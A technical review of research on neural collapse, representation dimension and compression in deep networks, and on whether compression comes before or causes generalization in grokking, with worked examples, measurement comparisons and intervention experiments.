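*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) found an extreme form of clustering in standard image classifiers trained long after they classified nearly every training image correctly. In the last layer before the output, the representations of each class converged to their class mean, and the class means became equally distant from one another. Three class means would form an equilateral triangle, and four a regular tetrahedron. The weights of the output layer lined up with the class means, and the network in effect chose the class with the nearest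 mean.

To measure the collapse, Papyan and colleagues split the covariance of the training representations into two parts. The within-class covariance Σ_W describes how examples scatter around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B describes how the class means scatter around their common centre. For C classes, their measure is

trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C,

where Σ_B⁺ is a form of matrix inverse that works even though the class means span only C − 1 directions. Later studies often use the simpler ratio trace(Σ_W) / trace(Σ_B), which divides the total variance within classes by the total variance between them. Both measures approach zero as the classes collapse.

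The participation ratio over all inputs falls along with these variance ratios, even though they don't count dimensions. For example, a layer might have 128 units and ten classes with equidistant means, with the examples in each class varying equally in every direction around their mean. If the total variance within classes is ten times the variance between them, the participation ratio is 115. It is 30 when the two variances are equal, 10.7 when the within-class variance is a tenth of the between-class variance, and 9 when the within-class variance is zero. Only the amount of within-class variance changes, so the participation ratio within each class stays at 128 until that variance reaches zero.

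Papyan and colleagues list better generalization among the benefits of collapse. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets and measured test accuracy when training error reached zero and again at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, but the median change over all 21 was only 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three declines were on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, where one network lost 2.7 points. Most generalization therefore happens before this late phase, at least on ordinary image tasks without grokking.

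A simplified model explains why training keeps moving the representations of examples that the network already classifies correctly. It treats each representation as a free variable that can take any position. The loss on an example then depends only on its position and label, so the best position for one cat is also the best for every other cat. Likewise, a cat mislabelled "dog" has the same best position as the dogs. A penalty on size, such as weight decay, keeps these positions finite. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) cites a series of proofs that this collapse of each class to a single position is optimal in such models. Sakamoto and Sato, who wrote the paper, object that these models ignore the inputs, because a real network can't place two similar images independently of each other.

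Collapse may spread backwards from the output. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. They call the experiment preliminary, but its result is consistent with the difference Kazanskii found between deep and early layers.

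### Weight decay and the timing of collapse

Collapse on the training examples can help a network generalize only if the representations of unseen examples collapse too. Sakamoto and Sato therefore start from the *population within-class variance*, which is the average squared distance between an example's representation and its class mean, over every example that could come from the class. They first rescale all representations so that the longest has length 1. Otherwise, a network could reduce the variance by making all its activations smaller.

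They prove that this variance limits the test error. Consider one pair of classes. Let v be the variance of the true class and m the distance by which its mean lies on the correct side of the boundary. The probability that an example of this class falls on the wrong side is then at most

v / (v + m²).

If m is 0.3, the bound is 50% for v = 0.09 and 10% for v = 0.01. The bounds for all the wrong classes add up, so with ten classes v has to fall to about 0.001 before the theorem guarantees an error rate below 10%. If the class mean is on the wrong side, m counts as zero and the bound is 100% no matter how tight the cluster is, so a lower variance helps only if the class means are already in roughly the right places.

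The same variance limits how much useless information a representation can hold. Suppose we add noise with variance σ² to each coordinate of the rescaled representation. The information that T carries about the input beyond what it reveals about the label then satisfies

I(X; T) − I(T; Y) ≤ (average of v over the classes) / (2σ²).

The left side is the excess information that the network discards in the compression phase of the information bottleneck. If v falls late in training, both this information and the bound on test error should fall with it. Sakamoto and Sato use this relationship to connect the compression phase to grokking.

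Another result gives an upper bound on the gap between the variance on the training examples and the population variance. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class, so four times as much data about halves it. It also grows with the size of the network's weights.

The other result concerns how long fitting and collapse take. With step size η and weight decay λ, the training loss reaches a chosen low level after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and the within-class variance on the training examples reaches a low level after a number proportional to 1/(λη). For λ = 0.01, collapse could therefore take about a hundred times as long as fitting, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the theorem doesn't rule out an earlier collapse, so the claim that collapse lags behind fitting has to rest on experiments. The proof also assumes a squared-error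 loss, a smooth activation function, a particular network shape and suitable initial weights.

In the main experiment, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They made the initial weights eight times larger than usual, a known way to induce grokking on images. After 100,000 steps, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88%. The within-class variance on the training set fell when test accuracy rose, not when training accuracy peaked. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier, and the pattern held at every strength they tried. They averaged the results over five runs. The network and optimizer don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions, which suggests that the link between weight decay and timing extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

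The estimated excess information also fell earlier under stronger weight decay, but with weight decay of 0.1 and 0.3 it lagged slightly behind the variance. These estimates are rougher than the variance measurements, and some were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. The trend is more credible than the values because a second measure of statistical dependence also showed it.

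A concurrent study by Han and colleagues found that neural collapse appears before generalization. Sakamoto and Sato attribute the disagreement to the measure Han and colleagues used, which also improves when class means move apart. The means move apart while the network is still fitting the training data.

### What wrong labels do to dimension

The changes described so far draw representations together. Wrong labels can spread them out. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues with 40% wrong labels, the local intrinsic dimension first fell and then climbed as the networks fitted the errors. They used a five-layer network for MNIST and a twelve-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each image, they took the distances r₁ to r_k from its representation in the second-to-last layer to its k nearest neighbours, and estimated

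local dimension = −k / [ln(r₁/r_max) + … + ln(r_k/r_max)],

where r_max is the largest of these distances. In a high-dimensional ball most of the volume lies near the surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. The logarithms are then close to zero and the estimate is large.

The curves show averages over 1,280 test images. With clean labels, the dimension settled at its lowest level when test accuracy levelled off at its peak. With wrong labels, the dimension never got as low as in the clean runs, and it later rose. Ma and colleagues saw similar trends with two other datasets, one of house numbers and one of photographs in 100 categories.

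In their explanation, a picture of a cat is mislabelled "dog". Its representation starts among the cats and moves closer to the dogs with each epoch. Because it has little in common with the dogs, it is an outlier among them, and the neighbourhood needs extra directions to accommodate it. This account is plausible but indirect, because it describes mislabelled training images, while the measurements come from test images. To explain those measurements, the distortion would have to spread to nearby images of correctly labelled cats.

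Whether a network fits wrong labels also depends partly on its regularization. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes the late rise in dimension as a tendency of poorly regularized networks. Regularization can also be too strong, as it was in Brown and colleagues' image classifiers, so a continued fall in dimension does not prove that a network is generalizing well.

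Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, compared the layers of trained image networks. Intrinsic dimension rose over the early layers and fell over the final ones, and its value in the last hidden layer predicted test accuracy. They did not find these results in untrained networks or networks trained on random labels. Training on real labels must therefore have produced the pattern, but comparing the layers of trained networks can't show when it developed. They also did not find these results with linear estimates of dimension, so the participation ratio, which is linear, might have missed them.

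The rise in estimated dimension over the early layers may not reflect a rise in true dimension. A layer can fold, flatten or stretch a sheet, but it can't turn a sheet into a solid, so the true dimension of the surface shouldn't rise from one layer to the next. Yet according to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), all previous studies found that estimates vary between layers. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) offers one explanation for an apparent rise. If 100 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbouring points are typically several units apart, so the strip looks like a line and its estimated dimension is about 1. If a layer then shortens the strip to a square, the estimate rises to 2, although the surface always had two dimensions. In that paper's artificial dataset, dimension fell steadily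 from layer to layer. Training can also stretch representations unevenly, so the same problem could affect comparisons between early and late training steps.

The extra complexity of memorization is easier to see in the weights. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) restricts training to a random subspace of the weights and finds the smallest number of dimensions that still allows about 90% of normal performance. A fully connected network needed 750 dimensions to learn MNIST, but 190,000 to memorize random labels for 50,000 MNIST images. That is 3.8 dimensions per label, and the number needed per label fell as the number of labels grew. However, this extra complexity can lie in how the network maps each image to its last-layer representation, without making the arrangement of those representations more complex.

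### Training inputs and unseen inputs

This possibility is the main problem with using compression as a sign of generalization. Suppose one network learns to recognize the ten digits and another learns a random label from 0 to 9 for each image. If both train until their classes collapse, the last layer of each maps the training images to ten equidistant points. In both networks, the within-class variance is zero and the participation ratio is 9. Someone who measures only the training images can't tell which network learned to recognize digits and which memorized labels.

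The theory gives no reason to expect random labels to prevent collapse. Hui and colleagues restate the collapse conjecture for all training sets with at least two distinct labels, whether or not the labels follow a pattern. They also point out that one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training set and behaves as a random function on everything else. This shows that such a network is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one or how long that takes. Ma and colleagues reported a rise in dimension, but they measured it on test images, so it doesn't conflict with collapse on the training set.

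The results of Sakamoto and Sato are also compatible with it. If a network has collapsed its training examples while unseen examples remain scattered, the gap between the two variances is large. By their theorem, this can happen only if the weights are large or there are few examples per class. Strong weight decay and plentiful data should therefore make compression on the training set more informative. A network is also least likely to memorize under those conditions.

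A more direct solution is to measure inputs outside the training set. The network that learned the digits should place most new images near the right class mean, while the other network has no rule for where to put them. Hui and colleagues did this for three types of network and five image datasets, using the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. On the training images, this ratio fell almost to zero in many of these settings. On the test images, it stayed well above the training value and did not become negligible in any setting.

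Training-set collapse and test-set collapse can even move in opposite directions. Hui and colleagues trained the same type of network on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and stopped each run at the same very low training loss. With more data, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly. Ranking these networks by training-set collapse would have put the worst one first. The reversal depends partly on stopping training at some point, as every real run does, since the training variance should eventually approach zero for every dataset size.

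Measuring the representations of unseen inputs uses up examples that could have served for training, and the usual collapse measure also needs their labels. Anyone with labelled test examples can compute test accuracy directly, so the geometric measure is useful only if it adds information. Hui and colleagues warn that a correlation between the two is unsurprising, because widely scattered representations would produce noisy decisions. A fall in test variance may therefore reflect little more than a fall in test error.

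Hui and colleagues propose a weaker test of collapse that, like the participation ratio and intrinsic dimension, needs no labels. It measures whether unseen inputs cluster around a few points, without checking whether each input is near the right one. The test could therefore use large amounts of unlabelled data, but it can no longer establish that a network generalizes, because a network that sorted new images at random into ten tight clusters would pass it perfectly.

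## Whether compression comes before or after generalization in grokking

A network that groks fits its training data thousands of steps before it can answer unseen questions, and this gap is long enough to show whether compression comes before generalization. Studies have variously found that compression happens long before generalization, at about the same time, or long after. A detailed study of one network gives a reason to expect the two to happen at about the same time.

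### From memorization to cleanup

Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The finished network places numbers on circles at five frequencies, and its score for each possible answer c to a + b is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

one for each frequency k. If c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With a single frequency the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is almost a tie. Waves of five different frequencies rarely peak together anywhere else, so their sum makes the right answer stand out.

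Because they knew the final rule, they could check how much of it was present at each training step. In one test, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and measured the loss, which shows how well the rule works alone. In the other, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training data, which shows how well the network performs without the rule.

The network memorized the training data during the first 1,400 steps, when its training loss fell even with the five frequencies removed. The rule formed between steps 1,400 and 9,400. Over this period, removing the five frequencies damaged the training answers more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues call the last phase, from step 9,400 to step 14,000, *cleanup*. During this phase, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, the memorizing components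 disappeared, and the test loss suddenly fell. The rule therefore formed well before the network could apply it to unseen sums, presumably because the memorizing components were still distorting its answers.

They attribute the cleanup to weight decay, because the rule gives the right training answers with smaller weights. Their networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay and did not grok without regularization.

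This account implies that compression should happen during cleanup and overlap with the rise in test accuracy. While the rule is forming, the network contains two solutions at once, so there is no reason to expect its dimension to fall much. Cleanup then removes the solution that is spread over many frequencies and keeps the one that needs ten directions. Nanda and colleagues did not measure dimension, but their measure of how strongly a few frequencies dominate the weights increased sharply during cleanup.

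Measures of overall complexity broadly fit this picture. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) estimated a network's complexity by compressing its weights, allowing some loss of precision, and measuring the resulting file. The file's size is an upper limit on the length of the network's shortest description. It rose as the networks memorized and fell as they generalized.

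*Grokking as Compression* (2023) used a different measure, the linear mapping number, which roughly counts how many different linear functions the network applies across its inputs. This number fell steadily between memorization and generalization on modular addition, permutations and a task with binary digits. On the binary task, it also rose briefly after generalization before falling again. The two measures of complexity therefore give slightly different timings, and neither counts dimensions.

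### A fall long before generalization

Kazanskii reports the largest lead of compression over grokking. Kazanskii trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers without attention, on addition modulo 97, and dated the "collapse" of the deepest layer to the first step at which its participation ratio was below half of its value at initialization. In the four of five runs that grokked, the collapse came at step 19,100 on average and grokking at step 283,400. Individual runs collapsed at roughly 15,000 to 25,000 steps and grokked at roughly 250,000 to 500,000.

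The same paper also describes a participation ratio that stays high for most of training and then collapses sharply near the grokking transition. Both descriptions concern ordinary training on modular addition, but this collapse can't be the fall that came 264,000 steps before grokking. The participation ratio may have halved early, held steady for a quarter of a million steps and then fallen again. It may also have dipped below half and recovered before the collapse, since the criterion records only the first crossing.

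An early drop in effective rank may have little to do with generalization. A network starts with random weights that spread over all directions, and weight decay shrinks them whether or not the network learns anything useful. In transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained on addition modulo 97, the initial weights had shrunk to 2% of their original size by step 4,000. The effective rank of the weight matrix they tracked had by then dropped to about 60% of its starting value, both in networks that grokked and in those that didn't. They therefore looked for compression only after that step.

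Kazanskii's weight decay was ten times weaker. It removed 0.01% of each weight per step, which would leave about 15% of the initial weights at step 19,100. The timing of the early collapse therefore fits the idea that the random starting weights were gradually decaying, but this may not be the cause, because the participation ratio of a layer's activations need not follow the rank of its weights.

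Networks that memorize but never grok can serve as controls, and Mehendale and Chopra trained seven such transformers. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank of the matrix fell by 15–23% in these networks, compared with about 60% in those that grokked. Counting the earlier drop, the networks that never grokked ended at roughly 46–51% of their starting rank. Under Kazanskii's definition of compression, a fall below half of the initial value, some of them would have counted as compressed even though they never generalized. Kazanskii's fifth run, which did not grok within its 500,000 steps, could have served as a similar control, but the comparison of collapse and grokking times excludes it.

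### Falls during and after the transition

With the early drop excluded, compression in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers happened close to the rise in test accuracy. All 29 networks that grokked had memorized their training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, and the correlation between the two times was 0.99. If memorization had triggered the compression, the steepest falls would have come at about the same step in every network.

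The fall took time, so whether it came after generalization depends on which part of the fall is measured. It started when test accuracy averaged 34%, about 1,900 steps before accuracy reached 95%. In 28 of the 29 networks, it started after test accuracy had passed 10%, typically by 1,750 steps. Compression therefore began after generalization if the threshold for grokking is 10% test accuracy, but before it if the threshold is 95%.

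Mehendale and Chopra also counted how many directions of each weight matrix they had to keep so that the network's outputs changed by no more than 10%. Each matrix needed 27 to 53 directions 3,000 steps before the 95% mark, and 11 to 17 at the mark. In three of the four matrices, the count was halfway through its fall between 960 and 740 steps before the mark, when test accuracy was about 60%. Nanda and colleagues' measure of the removal of memorizing components, applied to the same networks, reached its halfway point at almost the same time. This is good evidence that, for transformers on modular addition, much of the compression is the cleanup of memorizing components.

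In their MLPs, by contrast, effective rank stayed near its maximum while test accuracy rose to 95% at about step 12,600. It began to fall only around step 19,000, when test accuracy was already 100%, and had fallen about 10% by step 100,000. The fall came from a few strong directions growing stronger, and its size depended on a numerical setting of the optimizer. Networks continued from the same point with a different setting showed no fall. Compression came after generalization in all 45 MLP runs, but it would be wrong to read it as the removal of memorized answers.

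Khanh's *At-Grok Is Not Converged* reports the longest delays. Khanh trained MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 and tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which holds the vector for each number. This rank therefore measures the network's first representation as well as its weights, except that Khanh did not centre the vectors. To vary the speed of grokking, Khanh held the overall size of the weights fixed, at a different level in each set of runs.

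Khanh defined onset as the step at which median test accuracy reached 90%, and counted compression as complete once the effective rank had covered 90% of the distance from its value at onset to its final level. The typical gap between onset and complete compression was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. Requiring only 80% of the distance shortened the gap for addition to 11,500 steps, and requiring 95% lengthened it to 24,750. The gap was at least 10,000 steps under every setting Khanh tried.

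A measurement at the moment of grokking can therefore be far from the final value. In the MLPs, the effective rank at onset was three to five times its final level, and in transformers it was 1.3 to 1.5 times. In one comparison, two sets of runs had almost the same effective rank at onset, 46 and 48, but with further training one settled at 42 and the other at 12. The set that settled at 42 never exceeded about 99% test accuracy.

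Khanh's gap can't be negative, because the search for the end of compression starts at the onset. A fairer measure is the share of the total fall since initialization that had happened by the onset. In experiments without the fixed weight size, this share was 0.66 for the MLP and 0.87 for a transformer. In a separate set of runs, a similar transformer took another 27,000 steps to settle. So the same type of network can do most of its compression before it generalizes and finish compressing long after.

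Adding only LayerNorm to the transformer cut the share from 0.87 to 0.25. LayerNorm shifts and rescales the activations for each input so that they have a standard mean and spread. Khanh's test went against the explanation that LayerNorm delays compression by letting the network ignore the overall size of its activation vectors. With a simpler step that only rescales the vectors, the share stayed at 0.90, which failed the criterion Khanh had set in advance. These runs used few random starts and stopped at 60,000 steps, so the direction of the LayerNorm effect is more trustworthy than its size.

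Kazanskii's MLP also used LayerNorm, but its reported collapse came very early. LayerNorm may affect the embedding and the deepest layer differently, or the early collapse may be a different event from the one Khanh measured.

### Gradual change and the final layer

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues asked how much of the compression happens in each stage of training, whereas the studies so far look for the moment when it happens. They measured the critical dimension N_crit in the last hidden layer, which is lower when the classes are easier to separate. Their tasks were modular addition, combining permutations, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on three unknown bits of a 40-bit string.

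They wanted to test Kumar and colleagues' (2023) explanation of grokking, in which a network first fits the training data by adjusting its output while keeping its initial internal features almost fixed, and only later begins to learn better features. Taken strictly, this explanation implies that N_crit should stay level until grokking starts and then drop. Instead, N_crit fell gradually through every stage. On the training inputs, roughly 20–80% of the total drop came before grokking started, depending on the task and type of network. On the test inputs, 5–50% did.

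The figures for test inputs are the best evidence that something relevant to generalization improves before test accuracy does, since a network that only memorizes can also separate its training classes. But the share of the improvement on unseen inputs that came before the onset ranged from almost none in some settings to half in others. The task-relevant dimension and the radius of the class manifolds also decreased over training in all tasks, so part of the change in N_crit was compression.

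If the representations improve early, something else must keep test accuracy low. Chou and colleagues point to the *readout*, the final layer that turns a representation into scores for the possible answers. They measured alignment, which is how well the similarity between pairs of representations matches whether the two inputs share a label. When alignment is high, a newly trained readout would learn the labels quickly. Before grokking, alignment was much higher for training inputs than for test inputs. This difference peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100% and faded as the network generalized. It was much smaller in versions of the tasks that did not produce grokking.

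Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout learns faster than the representation and in a direction that favours the training examples. This is plausible, but their alignment calculation uses only the representations, not the readout's weights. It directly shows that the network had sorted its training inputs by label better than its test inputs. Testing whether the representation is good and the readout is bad requires a *linear probe*, a new readout trained on the frozen representations. If the probe does much better on test inputs than the network itself, the representations contained the information and the readout failed to use it.

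### Delays with other causes

Chou and colleagues used the same tools to reclassify a well-known example of grokking on images, the *Omnigrok* experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST. To delay generalization, *Omnigrok* multiplies the initial weights by more than four and trains on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The network ends at about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, a much older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98% on MNIST.

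During the delay, the accuracy of a linear probe fell and N_crit rose, so training was making the representations worse. The network's gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger than the probe's, which indicates that the readout had overfitted. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the delay and these problems disappeared. The late improvement thus looks like a recovery from damage caused by the training setup. In the arithmetic tasks, by contrast, N_crit was already falling during the delay.

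This result makes the MNIST experiment by Sakamoto and Sato harder to interpret, because they also enlarged the initial weights. If their training setup had the same side effects, the late fall in within-class variance could partly reflect recovery from damage done early in training.

The other case is *epoch-wise double descent*, in which test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again while the training loss keeps falling. Researchers usually induce it by giving some training examples wrong labels. In the example Chou and colleagues examined, N_crit rose and the representations' alignment with the labels fell while test accuracy was getting worse. During the recovery, the representations matched the noisy training labels better than the clean ones. A probe with clean labels did better than the network's own readout. Without the wrong labels, the second descent and the warning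 signs disappeared. The rise in N_crit agrees with Ma and colleagues' earlier finding that fitting wrong labels raises local intrinsic dimension.

Chou and colleagues call both cases spurious because the training recipes are unusual. That is a weak criterion, since grokking on arithmetic also depends on limited data and particular training settings. It is more useful to distinguish cases by whether the representations improve or deteriorate during the delay.

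A delay can even end with a rise in rank. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied three-layer linear networks trained on data with two features. Under strong weight decay, the network can settle into a state that uses only one feature. If the weight decay is then reduced, using both features gives a lower loss, but only the randomness of the training steps can push the network through the higher-loss states in between.

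The network learned both features in about 10 epochs when it started from ordinary random weights. When Ersoy and Wiesner started it in the one-feature state, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then jumped from rank 1 to rank 2. In a version with only 25 training examples, test error levelled off well above training error and then dropped sharply after about 1,500 epochs, which resembles a grokking curve. The experiment shows that delayed generalization can come from adding a missing direction. It doesn't show that arithmetic networks work this way, because these networks can't memorize their data and the researchers trapped them on purpose. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the name "grokking" may cover several phenomena.

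### How one network could give every answer

The main studies differ in almost every choice that affects timing.

| Study | Quantity | When compression counts | When generalization counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii, MLP | Participation ratio of the deepest layer | First value below half of the initial one | 99.9% of training accuracy, held for 100 steps | Compression about 264,000 steps earlier |
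| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Effective rank of one weight matrix | Steepest fall after step 4,000 | 95% test accuracy | Compression about 900 steps later |
| Khanh, MLP | Effective rank of the embedding | 90% of the fall remaining at onset | 90% test accuracy | Compression about 18,000 steps later |
| Chou and colleagues, both types | Critical dimension of the last hidden layer | No single moment | Onset of grokking | 5–50% of the drop on test inputs comes earlier |

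These choices could produce the disagreement even if the networks were the same. Suppose a network's participation ratio starts at 60, falls to 28 over the first 20,000 steps, and stays there until step 90,000, when test accuracy begins to rise. Over the next 20,000 steps, the ratio drops to 14 while test accuracy climbs to 99.9%, passing 90% at step 105,000. The ratio then drifts down to 7 by step 200,000.

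This network's compression can correctly be dated before, during or after grokking, depending on the rule used. Kazanskii's rule places it just before step 20,000, about 90,000 steps before the network grokked. A rule like Mehendale and Chopra's, which excludes the early fall and uses the steepest part of the remaining decline, places it during the transition. Khanh's rule places the end of compression near step 186,000, about 80,000 steps after the network grokked. Sixty percent of the total drop came before test accuracy started to rise.

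The starting point of the measurement makes the largest difference. Measuring from initialization counts the loss of random structure as compression, which affects Khanh's shares of 0.87 and 0.25, Chou and colleagues' percentages, and Kazanskii's collapse time. The end point matters too. In some of Khanh's runs with weak weight decay, the effective rank was about 22 at onset, held steady for a while, and much later fell to about 4 as the overall size of the weights doubled. Anyone who stopped measuring during the plateau would have taken 22 as the final value and found no delay.

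The accuracy threshold has a smaller effect. Training on 30% of the modular addition table leaves 6,587 test questions. Kazanskii's criterion allows at most six mistakes on them, while a 95% threshold allows 329. The stricter criterion lengthens Kazanskii's gap, but it would have to account for nearly all of the 264,000 steps to reverse the order. That seems unlikely, since Kazanskii describes the changes near the transition as abrupt.

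The result also depends on the layer and the type of measure, even within the same network. Khanh cites an experiment by AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) in which the rank of the embedding hardly changed while the next weight matrix compressed. Khanh also reviews work by Yunis and colleagues (2024), who found that low-rank weights appeared together with the drop in validation loss, and by Sivasankar (2026), who found that a measure of how well the parts of the Fourier-based rule work together reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. In the slower runs by Brown and colleagues, the intrinsic dimension of the last layer rose at the onset of generalization and then fell below its earlier level. A measurement taken at that peak would suggest that generalization comes with expansion.

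Nobody has tracked all of these quantities in one set of runs, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between networks. The evidence best fits a pattern of up to three falls in these quantities. The first happens early and also occurs in networks that never generalize. The second accompanies the rise in test accuracy, at least in transformers, and the third is slower and can continue long afterwards.

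### What "precedes" can mean

In Kazanskii's runs, the participation ratio took about 19,000 steps to halve, and another 264,000 steps passed before the network grokked. Compression did come before generalization, but with a delay this long, so did almost everything else that happened early in training. Memorization also comes before generalization in every grokking run, and nobody takes it as a sign that a network has found the rule.

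The early fall in dimension might still be necessary before the network can find the rule, and the remaining steps may be needed to find it. But then something other than that fall would determine when the network generalizes, and an account of grokking would have to explain those 264,000 steps.

Precedence would be more informative if networks that compressed later also generalized later. Mehendale and Chopra found this relationship for the fall that accompanies generalization, but Kazanskii's ordinary runs show little sign of it for the early fall. The collapse times had a standard deviation of only 2,000 steps, compared with 33,500 for the grokking times, so compression can't have led grokking by a fixed number of steps. It could have come at a fixed fraction of the grokking time, about 7%, but then the runs that collapsed later should also have grokked later, and the reported spreads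 imply a correlation close to zero. With only four runs, this is weak evidence against a link.

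## Whether compression causes generalization: intervention experiments

Even if compression always came shortly before generalization, something else, such as weight decay, could cause both. Several researchers have therefore tried to change the compression itself to see whether generalization changes too.

If compression is sufficient for generalization, forcing a network to compress should make it generalize, and if compression is necessary, blocking it should prevent generalization. If compression only helps, forcing it should make generalization happen earlier and blocking it should cause a delay. The main difficulty in testing this is that any change to the dimension of a representation also changes other parts of training.

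### Forcing representations to compress

Kazanskii added a penalty to the training loss for variance outside a layer's d* strongest directions. If the covariance eigenvalues of a layer with d units are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, the penalty is

λ_(d*+1) + λ_(d*+2) + … + λ_d.

With eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 and a target of d* = 2, it equals 2. Training then minimizes

task loss + s × (sum of the penalties for all hidden layers).

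The strength s is zero for the first 2,000 steps, which gives the network time to fit its training data. It then rises smoothly to its maximum:

s = s_max × (1 − cos πq) / 2,

where q goes from 0 to 1 over 333 steps in the main runs.

The main test trained an MLP with 128 units per hidden layer on 30% of the sums modulo 97. Without the penalty, grokking took 362,100 ± 111,000 steps on average. One of the five runs never grokked, and Kazanskii counted it as 500,000 steps, the full length of the run. With the penalty at its best settings, every run grokked, after about 7,000 steps on average. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

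A very weak penalty had little effect, and a very strong one destabilized training or prevented grokking. The starting step also mattered. Grokking took 21,900 steps on average when the penalty began at step 500, 7,000 when it began at step 2,000, 8,100 when it began at step 4,000, and 25,500 when it began at step 16,000. Kazanskii suggests that an early penalty disrupts useful features as they form, and that a late one is applied after the memorizing solution is entrenched. However, a few slow runs strongly affected some of these averages, and modular division showed no benefit from starting at an intermediate step. On that task, starting at step 500 or 1,000 worked best, and starting at step 16,000 worked better than any step in between, because one run in ten failed at each intermediate setting.

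The results for different targets are harder to interpret. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the number of steps to grokking on modular addition, in thousands.

| Target d* | Main sweep, ten runs | Separate analysis, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.0 ± 16.3 | |
| 4 | 17.6 ± 20.5 | |
| 8 | 15.2 ± 24.3 | 6.7 ± 1.2 |
| 16 | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 6.9 ± 1.6 |
| 32 | 8.0 ± 2.7 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
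| 48 | 14.5 ± 18.1 | |
| 64 | 7.0 ± 1.3 | 5.9 ± 1.1 |

Kazanskii concludes that targets of 8 or less make grokking slower and more variable, while targets from 16 to 64 work well. But a target of 48 did about as badly as 8 in the main sweep, and 8 did as well as 16 in the separate analysis. The main-sweep result for 8 is consistent with nine runs taking about 7,000 steps and one taking more than 80,000. The target seems to make little difference to a typical run.

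After a sharp initial drop, the participation ratio stayed higher in networks with higher targets, yet networks grokked at about the same time regardless of target. If low dimension drives generalization, a target of 16 should lead to earlier grokking than a target of 64, which leaves half the layer's directions free. Kazanskii infers that removing surplus directions matters more than reaching a particular number. That would make sense if the network stores memorized answers in its many weak directions. But the penalty may also restrain the network's activity in general, much like weight decay. Penalizing the same amount of variance in randomly chosen directions would help distinguish these explanations.

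The penalty must have done something besides halving the dimension early in training. In the separate analysis, the participation ratio fell to half its initial value between steps 3,700 and 3,900 for every target, and grokking followed 2,200 to 3,000 steps later. Networks without the penalty also reached half their initial value, but they needed another 264,000 steps to grok.

Stronger weight decay alone could also produce much of the speedup. When Kazanskii raised it from 0.1 to 1.0 and left out the penalty, all five runs grokked after 27,200 ± 43,900 steps, a thirteenfold speedup. If a single slow run explains the wide spread, the other four took between 5,000 and 8,000 steps, about as long as with the penalty. Combining the penalty with the stronger weight decay brought no further gain, which suggests that their effects overlap.

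The penalty was less reliable in transformers. In a network 32 units wide, the best settings cut the time to grokking on addition from 66,400 to 33,000 steps. With the same settings, only two of five runs grokked at a width of 64 and one of five at a width of 128, although every run at those widths grokked without the penalty. The target of 4 may have been too low for the wider networks. On the permutation task, the reported improvement from 72,600 to 48,900 steps may be due to chance, because the same settings averaged 48,900, 68,000 and 93,600 steps in three of Kazanskii's sweeps.

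### Forcing weights into low rank

Mehendale and Chopra forced compression by limiting the rank of a weight matrix W. They replaced W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W cannot exceed r. This factorization changes how training updates W even when r is large enough to allow full rank, so they compared each rank-limited network with one that was factorized in the same way but had no rank limit.

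This control reversed the conclusion for their MLP. The product form sped up grokking, and the rank limit slowed it down. An ordinary network grokked after 12,483 steps, the product form with a rank limit of 32 after 4,133, and the product form without a limit after 1,667. Without the control, low rank would have appeared to make grokking three times faster.

In their transformer, the finished solution needs about 13 directions of the weight matrix that feeds the hidden layer. Limiting that matrix to rank 32 barely changed the time to grokking, which was 14,350 steps compared with 14,100 for the control. At ranks 24 and 16, grokking came later on average, and one of five runs failed to grok at rank 24 and two of five at rank 16. Limiting the embedding, the network's first representation, did more harm. The solution needs only about eight of the embedding's dimensions, but 15 of the 20 limited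 runs failed. The embedding results are noisy, since four of five runs grokked at rank 24 but only one of five at rank 32.

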